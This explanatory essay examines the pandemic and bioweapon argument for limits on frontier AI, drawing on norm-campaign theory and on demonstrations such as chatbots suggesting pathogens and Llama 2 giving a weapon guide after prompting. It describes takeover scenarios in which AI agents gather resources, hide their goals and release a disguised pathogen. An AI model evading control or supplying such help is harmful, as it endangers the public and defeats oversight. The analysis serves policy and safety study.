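# Pandemics and bioweapons as an argument for limits on advanced AI

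## What the bioweapon argument about AI is

The bioweapon argument about AI is a group of arguments for restricting advanced artificial intelligence because it could cause a deadly pandemic, or because it is as dangerous as one. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have often made it since 2022, mostly about general-purpose AI systems, which answer questions, write computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. Some want governments to require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model, while others want development to slow down or stop. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the disclosure intensified the debate over slowing AI.

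People who warn of an AI catastrophe have a hard case to make, because there is no past example to reason from and experts disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence for policymakers, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of humans losing control of AI as "unusually ambiguous". Some experts find human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

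A pandemic needs much less explaining, because nearly every adult alive remembers a pathogen spreading, people dying and governments closing things down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on that memory in its discussion of bioterrorism, noting that quarantines and lockdowns caused a global recession and still did not stop COVID-19 from killing millions. Sundaram, who works on biological risk at the University of Cambridge, observes that people have often used the misuse of AI in biology as one of the most "evocative" examples of the harm AI could do.

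### Three versions

The comparison version of the argument is that AI is as dangerous as a pandemic and deserves the same effort. It does not depend on AI helping to cause a pandemic. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in May 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement does not identify who would cause the harm, so it leaves the remedy open. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up guardrails and institutions for AI, which is advice that fits almost any policy other than doing nothing.

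The misuse version of the argument is that a person could use AI to cause a pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, wrote a hypothetical scenario in which a splinter group uses AI tools to develop a dangerous respiratory virus. After more than a year, the virus has infected 850 million people and killed 60 million, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in *60 مليون وفاة في سيناريو افتراضي*. The researchers stressed that these figures were not a forecast.

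To make the misuse version of the argument, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one. If *N* people could do it and each has a small probability *p* of trying and succeeding in a given year, the expected number of attacks per year is *N* × *p*, and AI raises *N*. But a tenfold rise in *N* gives a tenfold rise in attacks only if the newcomers are as willing and competent as the people who could already do it, which is a large assumption. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the real risk depends on whom the tools help most.

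In the takeover version, an AI system causes the pandemic itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI threats, includes a hypothetical story in which AI agents accumulate resources and influence, then design and release a novel pathogen, disguising the release as a terrorist attack or a natural outbreak. The pandemic disrupts infrastructure and leaves the government less able to detect the rogue system or respond to it. Homeland Security Newswire, in *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, reports no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a bioweapons project, bought biological materials, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent, or released one.

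These versions call for different remedies because they identify different sources of danger. To counter human attackers, the Center for AI Safety proposes strict controls on access to AI with biological research capabilities, removing those capabilities from general-use systems, identity checks on customers, legal liability for developers, and public health defences such as wastewater monitoring. To guard against AI systems escaping control, it proposes more research on making models honest and robust, and keeping AI systems out of high-risk settings, including the unsupervised pursuit of open-ended goals, unless developers can prove them safe.

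The two versions also differ in that the pathogen is the whole danger in the misuse version but only one of several means in the takeover version. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, for example, also describes a system that provokes a war between great powers. A perfect defence against engineered pandemics would therefore answer the misuse version completely but leave most of the takeover version unanswered. A campaigner who worries most about takeover but talks mainly about terrorists risks persuading governments to prevent engineered pandemics without addressing the other ways an AI could take over.

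### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means an AI system causing harm by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by who or what is primarily responsible, because this helps show where to intervene. They add a category for systemic harms that no single actor intends, and they concede that many real risks have mixed causes.

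Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. In 2023, a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, a developer used the model to run an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT with the goal of "destroying humanity". ChaosGPT wasn't capable enough to make progress, but a capable successor would involve both a malicious person and a system that people might be unable to stop. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, makes the point that one dangerous capability can cause mass harm through malicious people, AI systems with the wrong goals, or simple failure.

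Both dangers depend on the same capability, which is much of why the bioweapon argument appeals to people who want limits on AI itself. A model that cannot design a pathogen can neither help a terrorist nor carry out a biological attack alone, so a cap on capability works against both dangers. Other remedies can reduce one danger while increasing the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers what happens if researchers succeed at alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. A system that reliably does as it is told is less likely to turn on people but more useful to a person who wants to kill them, so alignment research could contribute to a catastrophe caused by such a person.

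### What AI could add to an attack

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Researchers who measure uplift usually have to use harmless stand-in tasks, since a realistic trial could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

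Besides written instructions, an attacker needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that written instructions convey poorly. Sundaram thinks a chatbot's instructions are unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon, but she leaves open whether laboratory automation and more interactive AI-assisted training might lower that barrier. Much of the disagreement about the misuse version of the argument is about the same question.

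Open-weight models make the problem harder to contain. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and close accounts. Once anyone can download a model's trained parameters, users can remove its protections and run it offline, and the developer cannot enforce safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone who takes the misuse version of the argument seriously therefore has a reason to want rules that apply before release, because few measures work afterwards.

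The size of a model is a poor guide to its biological danger. Besides general-purpose chatbots, developers build specialised tools trained on DNA, protein or other biological data. *Silicon meets DNA*, in Hindustan Times, notes that a relatively lightweight model can design novel viruses that infect bacteria. A law that covers only the largest general-purpose models would miss such tools. According to enikos.gr's September 2026 summary of *New York Times* reporting, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, but thinks this could change as the specialised models improve.

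### Biological weapons and the rules against them

A biological weapon is a virus, bacterium or other disease-causing organism, or a toxin from a living thing, released to harm people. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of such weapons in war but not their manufacture. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibited states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring them. Sundaram explains that the Convention defines what it prohibits by purpose rather than by particular organisms or technologies, so making a biological weapon breaches it whether or not the maker uses AI.

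The treaties rest on a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct that states or other actors feel bound by. Campaigners for AI rules can present the rules as an extension of this norm, which political scientists call grafting. The fit is imperfect because the treaties forbid making a weapon, while the proposed rules would restrict a general-purpose technology that might help someone make one.

The treaties have mainly been concerned with state programmes, which have money, laboratories and trained staff. The Center for AI Safety counts at least 15 countries that ran one in the 20th century, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The misuse version of the argument is often about a lone attacker, who has none of that support. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI paper, examines individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start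 an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that currently make such an attack very unlikely, and leaves misuse by states for separate analysis.

The best-known American case falls between the two. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the FBI eventually concluded that one man had acted alone. He was a biological weapons researcher for the US government, with a state's training and access to its secure laboratories. In *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, the Romanian outlet Digi24 reports that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London sees AI as amplifying the expertise such people already have. Experts cited in the article consider well-resourced organisations the more immediate risk. The five Anthropic cases involved working scientists, so they fit that view better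 than the story of a novice with a chatbot. But they are weak evidence of hostile intent, because legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for outbreaks.

### Degrees of success

A speech and a statute both count as wins for a campaign, but they are very different wins. Outcomes fall on a scale of four levels:

1. **Attention.** Officials, journalists or the public discuss the danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes how a classroom exercise with chatbots led to a slew of news reports, which helped to alert policymakers at the highest levels.
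2. **Disclosure duties.** A law obliges developers to report what tests they ran, what they found or what went wrong.
3. **Required tests and safeguards.** A law forbids a company to release a model until it has met set conditions.
4. **A cap or pause.** A law limits how capable a model developers may train, or stops them for a time.

Levels 3 and 4 are frontier limits, meaning binding rules on training or releasing the most capable AI models, so voluntary action does not qualify. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, but a company can drop a precaution that no law requires. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, makes the same distinction, noting that Anthropic chose to block the five suspicious users and that no legal guardrails required it to.

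Downstream controls restrict what an attacker needs besides AI without restricting the AI model itself, so they belong on a separate scale from limits on AI. The leading example is synthesis screening, the practice of checking orders of synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives signed an open letter asking for stricter controls of this kind. A government could do everything the signatories asked for without slowing any AI company. Such controls are part of biosecurity, the wider set of measures that keep dangerous biological agents, materials and knowledge from misuse, and they may well save more lives than a frontier limit would.

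### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the bioweapon argument built support for limits on frontier AI. The best evidence would be experiments in which people who hear the argument become more willing to back binding rules than people who hear a different argument for the same rules, or none. Records of lawmakers citing biology when they adopt rules at level 3 or 4 would also be evidence, particularly if those rules cover more than biology. Attention alone is weak evidence, since more debate may not lead to a law.

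The other hypothesis is that the argument narrowed the debate to misuse by bad actors. It would be supported by laws and company policies that require tests of whether AI can help people make weapons but don't address loss of control, or by politicians repeatedly offering DNA screening instead of limits on AI. Provisions on loss of control that appeared alongside the biological ones, or soon after, would count against it.

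Critics have made similar complaints that are easy to confuse with this one. In an essay that Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wonders whether talk of doom distracts from the power, wealth and natural resources that AI companies consume, and says she does not know. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* includes the objection that a focus on individual attackers leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. Such a focus would neglect some kinds of misuse, but it could still leave plenty of attention for loss of control.

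Both hypotheses can be true at once. For example, a law that required companies to test AI models for bioweapon assistance before release, and addressed no other danger, would be both a frontier limit and a narrow one. The harder part of establishing either hypothesis is showing that the bioweapon argument caused the law, since the same law might have passed because of other worries, such as cyberattacks.

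Leading advocates also mix the versions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and his proposals included a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons. Bill Gates told a Financial Times summit that the most pressing dangers were biological and cyber misuse, and that a biological incident caused by AI could do far more damage than COVID-19, as the Chinese-language World Journal reported in *蓋茲示警：用AI製造生物武器 後果會比新冠嚴重*. He added that models slipping out of control might soon become a serious worry, and asked for independent audits of new models and large-scale monitoring of air, sewage and blood. The audits could help against either misuse or loss of control, while the monitoring would catch an outbreak early without limiting AI.

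## What theories of campaigning predict

Political scientists have spent decades studying why some campaigns end in a treaty while others, about harms just as bad, achieve little. They have mostly studied campaigns about human rights and weapons, so they had no stake in the present dispute over AI. Their theories suggest where the bioweapon argument should be strong and where it should be weak.

### What helps a cause succeed

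Much of this work goes back to Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a book about campaigners who work together across national borders. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, in *Building and Sustaining the Ecosystem of Transnational Advocacy*, call its framework a foundational reference point. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns did particularly well when they concerned legal equality of opportunity or bodily harm to people whom the public sees as vulnerable or innocent, especially when a short causal chain connects the harm to whoever is responsible.

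Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use this claim to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, organised by many of the same people, failed. They suggest it might also explain why norms against drinking and smoking gained force once the public learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke, which hurt people who had not chosen the risk. The bioweapon argument also concerns harm to people who did not choose the risk, because a virus made with AI's help could infect people who have never used a chatbot.

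The length of the causal chain matters because campaigners need someone to blame. In Keck and Sikkink's examples, a torturer is plainly responsible for his victim's pain. Blaming the head of a military regime takes another step, but most people accept it because soldiers follow orders. Activists managed to hold the World Bank responsible for damage from projects it funded. They had a harder time blaming the International Monetary Fund for food riots, because the chain was longer and much less visible.

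### From a campaign to an accepted rule

A norm entrepreneur tries to persuade others to accept a new standard of conduct. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, became one after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to promote the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm. Entrepreneurs first persuade a few governments to adopt it. Other governments then follow in a "norm cascade", because they want to conform, to look legitimate or to think well of themselves. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

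A norm rarely reaches the tipping point between the first stage and the cascade before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. It took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage. Some 48 more adopted it in the following twenty years.

Support from a third of the United Nations' 193 members, about 64 states, would mean little by itself for frontier limits. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The landmine ban spread although the United States refused to join, but a frontier limit without the United States would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google free to keep developing frontier models. Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that little changes before the tipping point without strong domestic movements. Progress toward limits would therefore depend heavily on whether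 the bioweapon argument persuades Americans.

Richard Price described grafting in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the landmine campaign. The laws of war already condemned weapons that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Campaigners argued that mines do this because they can lie in a field for years and maim whoever steps on them, so a ban would apply an old rule to one more case. In earlier work, Price had argued that the prohibition on chemical weapons lasted partly because people associated them with poison, which was already illegal in war.

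Such connections are rarely obvious, and campaigners have to build them. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of female genital mutilation. Opponents won little support while they called it "female circumcision", because the name linked it to male circumcision, which many societies value. They gained support after they renamed it and campaigned against it as "violence against women", which tied the practice to established human rights norms. Campaigners for AI rules have an easier start, because nearly every government already accepts that nobody should make a biological weapon.

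A new norm grafted onto an existing one also has to suit the beliefs of the people who receive it. Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) compares two foreign ideas that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One was "common security", a idea from Cold War Europe that Asian advocates recast as "cooperative security". The other drew on humanitarian intervention and would have had ASEAN address its members' internal problems. It conflicted with ASEAN's rule against interference and fared much worse. Acharya concludes that local people usually adapt a foreign norm to fit what they already believe, which he calls localisation. He finds that more disputes over norms end this way than in outright acceptance or rejection.

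Localisation needs local advocates. An article summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative argues that Southeast Asian governments never localised the "responsibility to protect", the idea that states must protect people from mass atrocities. The reasons it gives are that the idea's main advocates were outsiders and that many governments saw it as a threat to their sovereignty.

If Acharya is right, legislators who hear the bioweapon argument will keep the parts that fit their existing beliefs. Nearly every legislature already believes in keeping weapons away from terrorists, but far fewer believe in forbidding a domestic company to build its next product. A legislature could therefore pass a law aimed at terrorists, place no limits on the company, and sincerely believe it had accepted the whole argument.

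### Why established organisations take up some causes

Good causes do not always attract campaigns. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, notes that campaigners have won bans on several weapons since the early 1990s but have overlooked at least as many comparable ones. She says much of the difference comes from decisions by the best-connected organisations in a network. E-International Relations' *Review* of her later book lists the United Nations, the World Health Organization and Human Rights Watch among these "gatekeepers".

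The campaign against autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", shows how a gatekeeper can make a cause prominent. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and his colleagues had promoted the idea since 2007. According to Carpenter's account on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, it became prominent internationally in 2012, when Human Rights Watch took it up and published a report. In the later book *"Lost" Causes*, Carpenter finds that the people who run gatekeeper organisations judge a cause partly on its merits and partly on its connections to particular organisations, individuals and other issues.

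Biology gives AI some of those connections. A warning about engineered viruses fits the work of weapons organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative more obviously than a warning about runaway machines does. But these groups have their own habits and expertise. Finnemore and Sikkink describe economists at the World Bank resisting anti-poverty norms because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. In the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create agencies for cleaning up the sea and to staff them with like-minded ecologists. Biosecurity specialists will probably propose biosecurity measures, including downstream controls. Those may be the right measures, but they would not give campaigners the pause they want.

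### Four causes compared

The table below scores four causes on five features that these theories associate with success, or that campaigners commonly rely on. Scores run from 0 to 2, and higher scores favour the campaign, so a short causal chain gets a 2. The scores are rough judgements, and weighting the features equally is a simplification that none of the theorists proposed. The pandemic scores are for the misuse version of the argument, in which the attacker is the culprit.

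| Cause | Bodily harm | Identifiable victims | Short causal chain | Clear culprit | Existing norm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| AI-enabled pandemic | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| AI job loss | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| AI takeover | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Landmines meet almost all the criteria. They kill people and blow off limbs, they cause these injuries directly, and survivors can show diplomats and journalists what happened to them. The culprit is less clear, because whoever laid the mine may have left years earlier and often nobody knows who it was. Campaigners focused instead on the weapon and on the governments that made, stored and used it. They could also appeal to an existing norm, the rule against indiscriminate weapons.

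An AI-enabled pandemic also involves bodily harm on a large scale, but it has no identifiable victims so far. The causal chain is short because the attacker releases a pathogen and people fall ill, though the disease may pass through many strangers before reaching a given victim. The attacker is a clear culprit because he means to kill. The Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention already establish a norm against biological weapons.

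Someone who loses a job loses their income. Unemployment can also damage health, but only indirectly, so job loss scores 0 for bodily harm. The victims are real people who can tell their own stories. The causal chain is short when an employer buys software and dismisses the staff who did the same work, but longer when weak sales could explain the dismissals just as well. The employer and the software company are both easy to name, but usually neither has done anything illegal. Many countries require notice or redundancy pay. Campaigners can build on those rules, but the rules are based on the assumption that employers may replace people with machines.

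Takeover scores 2 for bodily harm because the most familiar takeover stories end in mass death, though in other scenarios people lose power but survive. It has no victims yet. Its causal chain is the longest of the four: a developer trains a system, the system acquires the wrong goals, hides them, gains resources, defeats attempts to stop it and then kills people. Experts dispute nearly every step. The developer would be easy to identify but would not have intended the harm, and shaming the AI system would achieve little. Campaigners can appeal to the existing norm that companies should keep dangerous products safe, but it is rather general.

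Changing any one score by a point still leaves the pandemic well ahead of takeover. The order of job loss and takeover is much less secure, since doubling the weight on bodily harm would put takeover ahead of job loss by 6 to 5.

Price would object to predicting a campaign's success from the harm alone. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states have never singled out in this way. If he is right, the table describes what campaigners can use, but the outcome also depends on how they use it and on luck.

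### Imagined and borrowed victims

No one is known to have died in an AI-enabled biological attack, so the bioweapon argument does not give AI risk the identifiable victims it otherwise lacks. Its examples are either imagined victims, like the dead in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scenario, or victims of COVID-19.

COVID-19 has identifiable victims, but no AI system killed them, and many of their relatives blame somebody else. In Britain, for example, bereaved families campaigned for a public inquiry into the government's handling of the pandemic. The victims of the 2001 anthrax letters are a closer example because they died in a deliberate biological attack. But the attack happened long before modern chatbots, and the FBI blamed a government scientist, so their deaths are a better argument for supervising laboratories than for limiting AI.

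This deprives the campaign of testimony, an ordinary campaign tool in which people affected by a harm describe what happened to them. Keck and Sikkink stress its value. A landmine survivor can answer questions about landmines, but a COVID-19 survivor who can describe a ventilator can't tell a legislator anything about what an AI model contributed.

The gap is less serious than the 0 in the table makes it look. Keck and Sikkink's claim is about victims who seem vulnerable or innocent, and people can recognise innocence without knowing a victim's name. A pandemic kills frail people and bystanders, who fit that description well. The theory does not depend on the results of experiments on how much an identified victim changes people's reactions. Adding a point for the public's memory of COVID-19 would raise the pandemic's total to 9, level with landmines.

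### The attacker and the developer

A larger difficulty is that the pandemic scenario scores high because the blame falls on the attacker, while limits on frontier AI restrain the developer. The scores for the causal chain, the culprit and the norm all have to change when a campaigner asks for limits on the company that made the model.

The developer's causal chain scores 0 because it runs through several other decisions. The developer trains and releases a model, a user gets past any safeguards, the model's help turns out to matter, and the user completes the laboratory work and releases the pathogen. The developer scores 1 as a culprit because it is easy to name but did not want the attack. The existing norm also drops to 1, because selling a general-purpose chatbot is not making a weapon. Bodily harm stays at 2 and identifiable victims at 0, so the total is 4, the same as for AI takeover.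 On these scores, the whole advantage of talking about bioweapons comes from blaming the attacker, whom frontier limits do not directly restrain.

The theories therefore predict wide support for action, because nobody speaks up for attackers. They also predict that remedies will tend to target attackers. Governments can punish them, check people's identities before they use a model, or stop attackers from buying synthetic DNA. Governments can also require developers to test whether a model would help an attacker, which is a real burden on developers but covers only the danger from attackers.

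Keck and Sikkink described the same tradeoff in older campaigns. Problems that people can blame on deliberate acts are easier to campaign about than problems built into the way a society works, so skilled campaigners look for a deliberate act inside the larger problem. A campaign about violence against women can reduce some of the effects of patriarchy but leaves the rest of it in place. The misuse version of the bioweapon argument is similar. It gives campaigners a single villain, a terrorist with a chatbot, which they lack when the problem is competition between AI companies or the difficulty of controlling very capable systems.

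Landmine campaigners shifted attention from the people who laid mines to the weapon itself, and won rules on it, because a mine is indiscriminate whoever lays it. A general-purpose AI model is a harder target, since most of its users want help with homework or computer code, and even most questions about viruses come from people who mean no harm. Open-weight models may be the closest parallel, since a developer that has released one no longer controls it, a bit like an army that has left a minefield behind. The bioweapons argument should therefore work better against open-weight releases than against models that a company keeps on its own servers.

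Evidence of what a developer knew could also shorten the causal chain. Suppose a company tests a model, finds that it would help a novice make a weapon, and releases it anyway. The company would then resemble the World Bank more than the International Monetary Fund, because it chose to supply the help knowing what it could do. This gives campaigners their best argument for extending blame from the attacker to the developer, and it most naturally supports required tests and safeguards. The case for a capability cap or a pause would need a further argument about dangers the tests might miss.

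### Harms that have not happened yet

The main objection to all these predictions is that the theories came largely from campaigns about harms that had already happened, such as slavery, torture and landmines. Finnemore and Sikkink say they reason by induction from existing research, and they acknowledge that scholars had no criteria for predicting when a norm would reach its tipping point. Explaining a past victory is also easier than predicting one, because people can always find some feature of the winning cause that looks decisive afterwards.

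The campaign against killer robots is a partial answer. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why humanitarian organisations set out to ban a kind of weapon that did not yet exist and that the public barely knew about, rather than depleted uranium munitions or drones. The case shows that gatekeepers will take up a harm that has not happened, even when existing harms compete for their attention. But for a long time the campaign got no further than the agenda, and by the end of 2025 it still had no treaty banning the weapons.

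A better reply is the 1995 protocol in which states agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used them on the battlefield. Campaigners did not need a laser victim because everyone already knew what blindness was. The bioweapon argument also links a familiar harm to a new cause, so it could succeed without past victims. But governments gave up little by banning a weapon with a single purpose, and they would give up far more by restricting general-purpose AI. The laser ban is therefore better evidence that people will act against a harm that has not yet happened than that they will accept limits on frontier AI to prevent one.

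## The campaign's record: statements, testimony and demonstrations

Early evidence in the debate about AI and biological weapons came from chemistry. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues published a paper about software that a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used to design medicines. Conference organisers had asked the company to talk about how people might misuse such tools, so the researchers set the software to look for toxic molecules instead. It produced designs for deadly molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022).

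People remembered the result because it took so little effort to turn a tool for finding medicines into one for finding poisons. But the software only produced designs, and someone would still have had to make the molecules and find a way to use them. Poisons also don't spread from person to person, so the experiment was not evidence about pandemics.

The wording shifted toward biology almost at once. Tech Brew's headline mentioned chemical weapons, but its opening lines claimed that people could easily invert the algorithms to develop "bioweapons". King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), combined the two as "biochemical". In November 2023, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) asked readers to imagine terrorists generating thousands of new pathogens,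 just as scientists had done with chemicals. Semafor's reporter was sceptical and used the comparison to show how much laboratory work would remain. Even so, designing a small molecule is very different from designing a virus that can infect people and spread.

Urbina and his colleagues meant their paper as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. It concerned a specialised tool, so it offered little direct support for the limits that later campaigners wanted on large general-purpose models.

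### The spring of 2023

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing, to brief officials on how AI could help terrorists, which is the misuse version of the argument. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

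Anthropic had hired Casagrande's biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific, to spend more than 150 hours testing whether Claude would give out harmful biological information, and left him free to tell the government what he found. According to a passage from Bloomberg's story reproduced in Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), he turned to Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, to buy synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) names a different company's chatbot. It reports that Esvelt got the recipe from ChatGPT and packed the tubes himself, and that a colleague took the box to the meeting.

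The box worked as a prop because officials who couldn't judge a page of virology could see that somebody had bought the parts. It did not demonstrate the skill needed to assemble them. According to Bloomberg's own account, the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work. On the blog Chemjobber, a chemist scoffs that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. The comparison is a little unfair, since a steak would not have shown that anyone could get the DNA. But the buyer was an MIT professor, whom a supplier has more reason to trust than a stranger. If the purchase was the worrying part, the natural remedy is better checks on people who buy DNA.

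The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement that May. It used the comparison version of the pandemic argument, and it was persuasive almost entirely because of who signed it. Heads of the leading AI companies signed alongside academics who had criticised them. They could all sign because the sentence didn't specify how AI might cause harm or what policy should follow.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a classroom exercise at MIT. An instructor's team asked students with no scientific training to find out whether chatbots would help someone like them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and offered practical advice on obtaining them. The paper concludes that chatbots will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as researchers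 credibly identify them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

The demonstration was persuasive because the students were novices. When an expert extracts something alarming from a chatbot, a listener can attribute it to the expert's knowledge, but nobody could say that about these students. However, the exercise could not show uplift, because no student tried to do what the chatbots described and there was no comparison group using only a search engine. The news coverage still reached senior policymakers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

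Esvelt was the last-named author of the MIT paper and also helped fill Casagrande's box. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI too. So the two demonstrations came from a small circle of people who knew each other's work, and officials who heard about both should have given them less weight than two independent warnings.

### Two to three years

Dario Amodei made the argument to the Senate on 25 July 2023. The other witnesses were the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Amodei's prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), sorts the dangers of AI by when they might arrive. He wrote that bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy were already present. In two to three years, AI might be good enough at science for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, especially in biology. Later, autonomous systems might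 become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity as a whole.

Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. Long-term risks, he wrote, were so abstract and distant that policymakers would find them hard to approach, and it might be best to tackle them indirectly, "by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". He was therefore openly using the argument about misuse to introduce the problem of loss of control. He had paid for months of research on biological risks, and most of his warning was about them, so biology was not a pretext. But he chose to lead with it partly because he thought legislators would find it easier to act on.

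Amodei's forecast was fairly careful. Anthropic and its outside experts had found that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps if nobody put suitable safeguards in place. The sentence he spoke aloud, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, omits the condition about safeguards. Newspapers shortened the forecast further. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports his fear that AI could help create bioweapons "in as little as two years".

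A date makes a warning urgent, because a senator can compare it with the next election. It also makes it easier to show that the speaker was wrong, although the condition about safeguards gave Amodei some protection, since he could say the safeguards had worked if no attack had happened by July 2026. A fairer test is whether models could do what he predicted by that date, which researchers have tried to measure in trials.

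The evidence behind the forecast was mostly secret. Amodei described it only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He had a good reason to withhold the rest, since a full account might have helped an attacker, but most listeners had to rely on a company's claims about its own product.

He asked for far more than protection against biological attack. New models would have to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release, with biology and other national security risks as the highest priorities. The tests "could" also measure whether a system was able to escape control. He warned that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and said that this might be necessary. Within a few pages, the testimony had moved from bioweapons to limits on frontier AI. Its weak point was the word "could", which made the control tests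 optional, so a legislator might accept the biological tests and drop the others.

Reuters reported the senators' reaction under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quoted Amodei's phrase about an "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Bengio had proposed international controls modelled on those for nuclear technology, and Russell had explained why AI is harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies. Some of the coverage included their warnings, but they made fewer headlines.

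### The exchange with Zuckerberg

On 13 September 2023 senators held a closed meeting, the AI Insight Forum, with about two dozen technology executives, researchers and critics. One of them was Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology. He said that engineers working for him had tested Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and that after some prompting it had given them a detailed guide to making a biological weapon.

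According to people who attended, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris replied that they couldn't, and that Llama 2's guidance was more detailed. One senator remembered the exchange as a rare moment when people paid close attention, since nearly all the speakers had been calling for innovation with safeguards. Zuckerberg (2023) had made much the same call in his prepared opening, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*.

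Journalists were not allowed in, so the record consists of what participants said later, and they disagree about who won. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* describes Harris criticizing Zuckerberg in person. In Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, Zuckerberg's reply makes the audience laugh at Harris.

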